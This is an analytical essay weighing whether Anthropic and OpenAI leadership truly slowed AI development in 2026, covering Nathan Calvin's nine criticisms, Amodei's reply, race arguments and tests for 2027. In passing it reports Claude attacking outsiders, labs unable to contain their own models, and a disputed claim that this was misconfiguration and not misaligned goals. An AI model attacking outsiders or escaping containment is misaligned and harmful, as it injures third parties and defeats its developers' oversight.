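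Altman published an essay, written with Greg Brockman, a few hours after Amodei's. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman's accompanying statement that limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people "can increase over time" as safety measures and human abilities improve. Altman had already written in 2023 that leading labs might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The limit he now wants has no number or way to measure it, so it doesn't yet restrict any model that OpenAI plans to train.

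### Calvin's nine items and Amodei's reply

In October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked how Anthropic's conduct over the past year fitted its mission. His immediate concern was a draft AI safety bill by the company that had leaked. Mowshowitz gives Calvin's list:

1. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips.
2. It had made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
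3. Claude now led 26% of the company's AI development tasks.
4. The company was spending heavily on computing power to speed up its own AI research.
5. It had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop alone if it could not show that the risks were under control.
6. It was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its safety policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally.
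7. It had told Congress in a letter, which it later walked back, that Claude's attacks on outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals.
8. After the White House accord, it had commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
9. It had shared a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

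Amodei replied on 21 October. He described the first four as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better, and took responsibility for them.

He then listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos models, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* and refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for some purposes. It had also backed export controls, turned away companies based in China, published long reports on its models' risks and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

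The Mythos delay is the strongest of these. Constantin reports that Anthropic had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few cyberdefense partners. Amodei thinks the delay used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is believable, because Anthropic says that by October a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The rival took eight months to come close, and Mythos was not generally available for the first four.

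Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, was delighted that Amodei had answered in such detail and accepts that the decisions were costly. He suspects that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, though he doesn't think any was a scheme.

Amodei's list answers the charge that Anthropic never sacrifices anything, but it does much less to answer Calvin's first four items, which are about acceleration. None of the nine decisions slowed Anthropic's development of new models, and a lab could sincerely make all nine sacrifices while speeding up its research as fast as it could. Even the Mythos delay affected only who could use a model that the company had already trained.

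The three mistakes Amodei conceded all concern what Anthropic told or proposed to other people, not how much it built or how quickly. Leaders protecting their original decision would concede the same things, and so would leaders who had looked hard at their spending and concluded that it was right. An observer therefore can't learn much from the concessions about which kind of leader Amodei is.

### Two readings of the second essay

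In Part 2, Amodei asks for much more caution without revising the case for Anthropic. He writes, "Our theory of change remains the same today," meaning that Anthropic makes AI safer overall by building carefully and leading others to do the same. He still thinks the company's record validates the strategy, despite many mistakes.

On one reading, the calls to slow down are a sound strategy adjusted for faster progress. On this view, a careful lab should move quickly while models are weak and slow down as they become dangerous, and it can best persuade others when it is ahead. Amodei's version of the theory includes building AI "at the pace needed to get it right", so he can slow down without contradicting it.

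RogerDearnaley, the commenter who compared the two labs' delays, argues that it is rational for Anthropic to ask every lab to slow down while refusing to stop unilaterally. In a hypothetical where things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if another lab does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because staying in the race doesn't guarantee that Anthropic wins it. Suppose Anthropic has a one in three chance of winning, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it wins and 60% if another lab does. The overall chance of a good outcome is then ⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 60%, or about 67%. Leaving would be just as good if the remaining labs, with one fewer competitor, slowed down enough to raise their own chance from 60% to 67%. The case for staying therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds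 up the others, which nobody has measured.

The other reading is that Amodei has acknowledged evidence against the strategy without questioning its premise. Critics of the labs long warned that a race would produce AI that improves too fast to control and companies that can't contain their own models. Amodei now reports both, including at Anthropic, and treats them as reasons for everyone to slow down. On this reasoning, rivals copying Anthropic would confirm the race to the top, and growing danger would make a careful lab more necessary, so it is difficult to see which result would count against the theory.

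Karpf holds a milder version of this view. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and wrote in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which did go ahead. Karpf also thinks that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. The November measures are harder to reconcile with his claim that every proposal helps the company, because its rivals have not had to accept the same delay.

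Nate Soares has a more basic disagreement with Amodei, over how much developers can reduce the risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it, and that governments need to stop its development by treaty. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that developers' choices can make the risks very small. If Soares is right, a more careful leader barely improves the odds and a six-week delay is useful mainly if it makes a treaty more likely, whereas each improvement in how labs build their models could matter a great deal if Amodei is right.

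Mowshowitz takes a position between them. He thinks Anthropic looks very good if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. He adds that a company can be the best available option and still be inadequate.

### Applying the test

| Action | Cost to the lab | Did it wait for others? | Did it revise the belief in doubt? |
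|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside evaluators | Some secrecy and staff time | No | No |
| Anthropic: pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | Time in a close race | No | No, but it put safeguards ahead of speed |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research | Small | No, though it wants a much longer wait in law | No |
| Anthropic: over 100 staff moved to safety and security | Slower capabilities work, perhaps for a long time | No | No, but it changed priorities |
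| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models paused | Lost sales | No | No |
| OpenAI: some development paused after incidents | Unclear | Apparently not | No |
| OpenAI: pretraining loss published | Information useful to rivals | No | No |
| OpenAI: outside assessors | Some secrecy and staff time | It matched Anthropic's promise | No |
| OpenAI: support for pacing and for limits on superintelligence | None yet | Yes | No: it accepts that AI may need limits, as Altman did in 2023, but not that OpenAI should stop building |

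Musk's agreement would belong with the last of these, since agreeing costs nothing until something follows from it.

Anthropic has changed its behaviour. Moving senior researchers is probably the best evidence, because a company can't easily fake it and has to do without those people while they are gone. The pause on releases is more ambiguous. It may ease the pressure on rivals, who won't have a new Claude to compete with, but after 14 days Anthropic can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so it could end the pause with a larger lead.

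These actions count against the harshest version of the escalation charge, in which the leaders can't respond to bad news at all. They are weaker evidence about whether those leaders would notice that the whole strategy was wrong, because people who are overcommitted to a strategy may still slow down when they see a specific danger.

OpenAI has done less to slow down that outsiders can verify. Its disclosure was generous, and its support for common limits may matter more than anything one lab does alone. But it has mostly let outsiders see more of what it does, and has not announced a planned delay like Anthropic's.

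### What the next year would show

The first date to watch is January 2027, when Anthropic is due to begin the delayed run. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. Starting on time would be weak evidence of a change of course, since the company might have lost patience rather than finished its safeguards. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic first published the safety standard for starting the run and the METR team confirmed that the company had met it.

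A better test would come if another lab's model overtook Claude while the restrictions were still in force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would have a 60% chance of keeping them if its leaders were putting safety ahead of competitive position, and a 20% chance if they were not. Keeping them would then triple the odds that the change is real. If the company instead dropped them, arguing that it must first regain the lead to influence others, it would have gone back to its old strategy as soon as that strategy conflicted with the new one.

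Calvin's first four items also become more useful with time. Amodei could say in October that the chip team, the computing deals and the spending on faster research predated his call for pacing, but he will not be able to say that about deals signed in 2027. If the share of computing power that Anthropic spends on speeding up its own research falls, or at least stops rising, the slowdown is reaching the work that causes the acceleration.

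Congress may well pass nothing. If so, a lab adapting a sound strategy would probably keep the 14-day wait and perhaps lengthen it, while a lab explaining away contrary evidence would be more likely to let the experiment lapse and blame the lack of a law. Comparable evidence that OpenAI is adapting would be a delay that no incident forced on it, or a number for the limit it wants on superintelligence, applied to its next model.

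If the race to the top works as Amodei believes, other labs should also copy the measures that slow Anthropic down, not only the evaluators and disclosures. For example, Google or OpenAI might adopt its own waiting period before any law required one. That would be better evidence for the strategy than anything in either essay. If no lab has done so by the end of 2027, Amodei should count it against the theory, and it would be worth asking him now whether he agrees.
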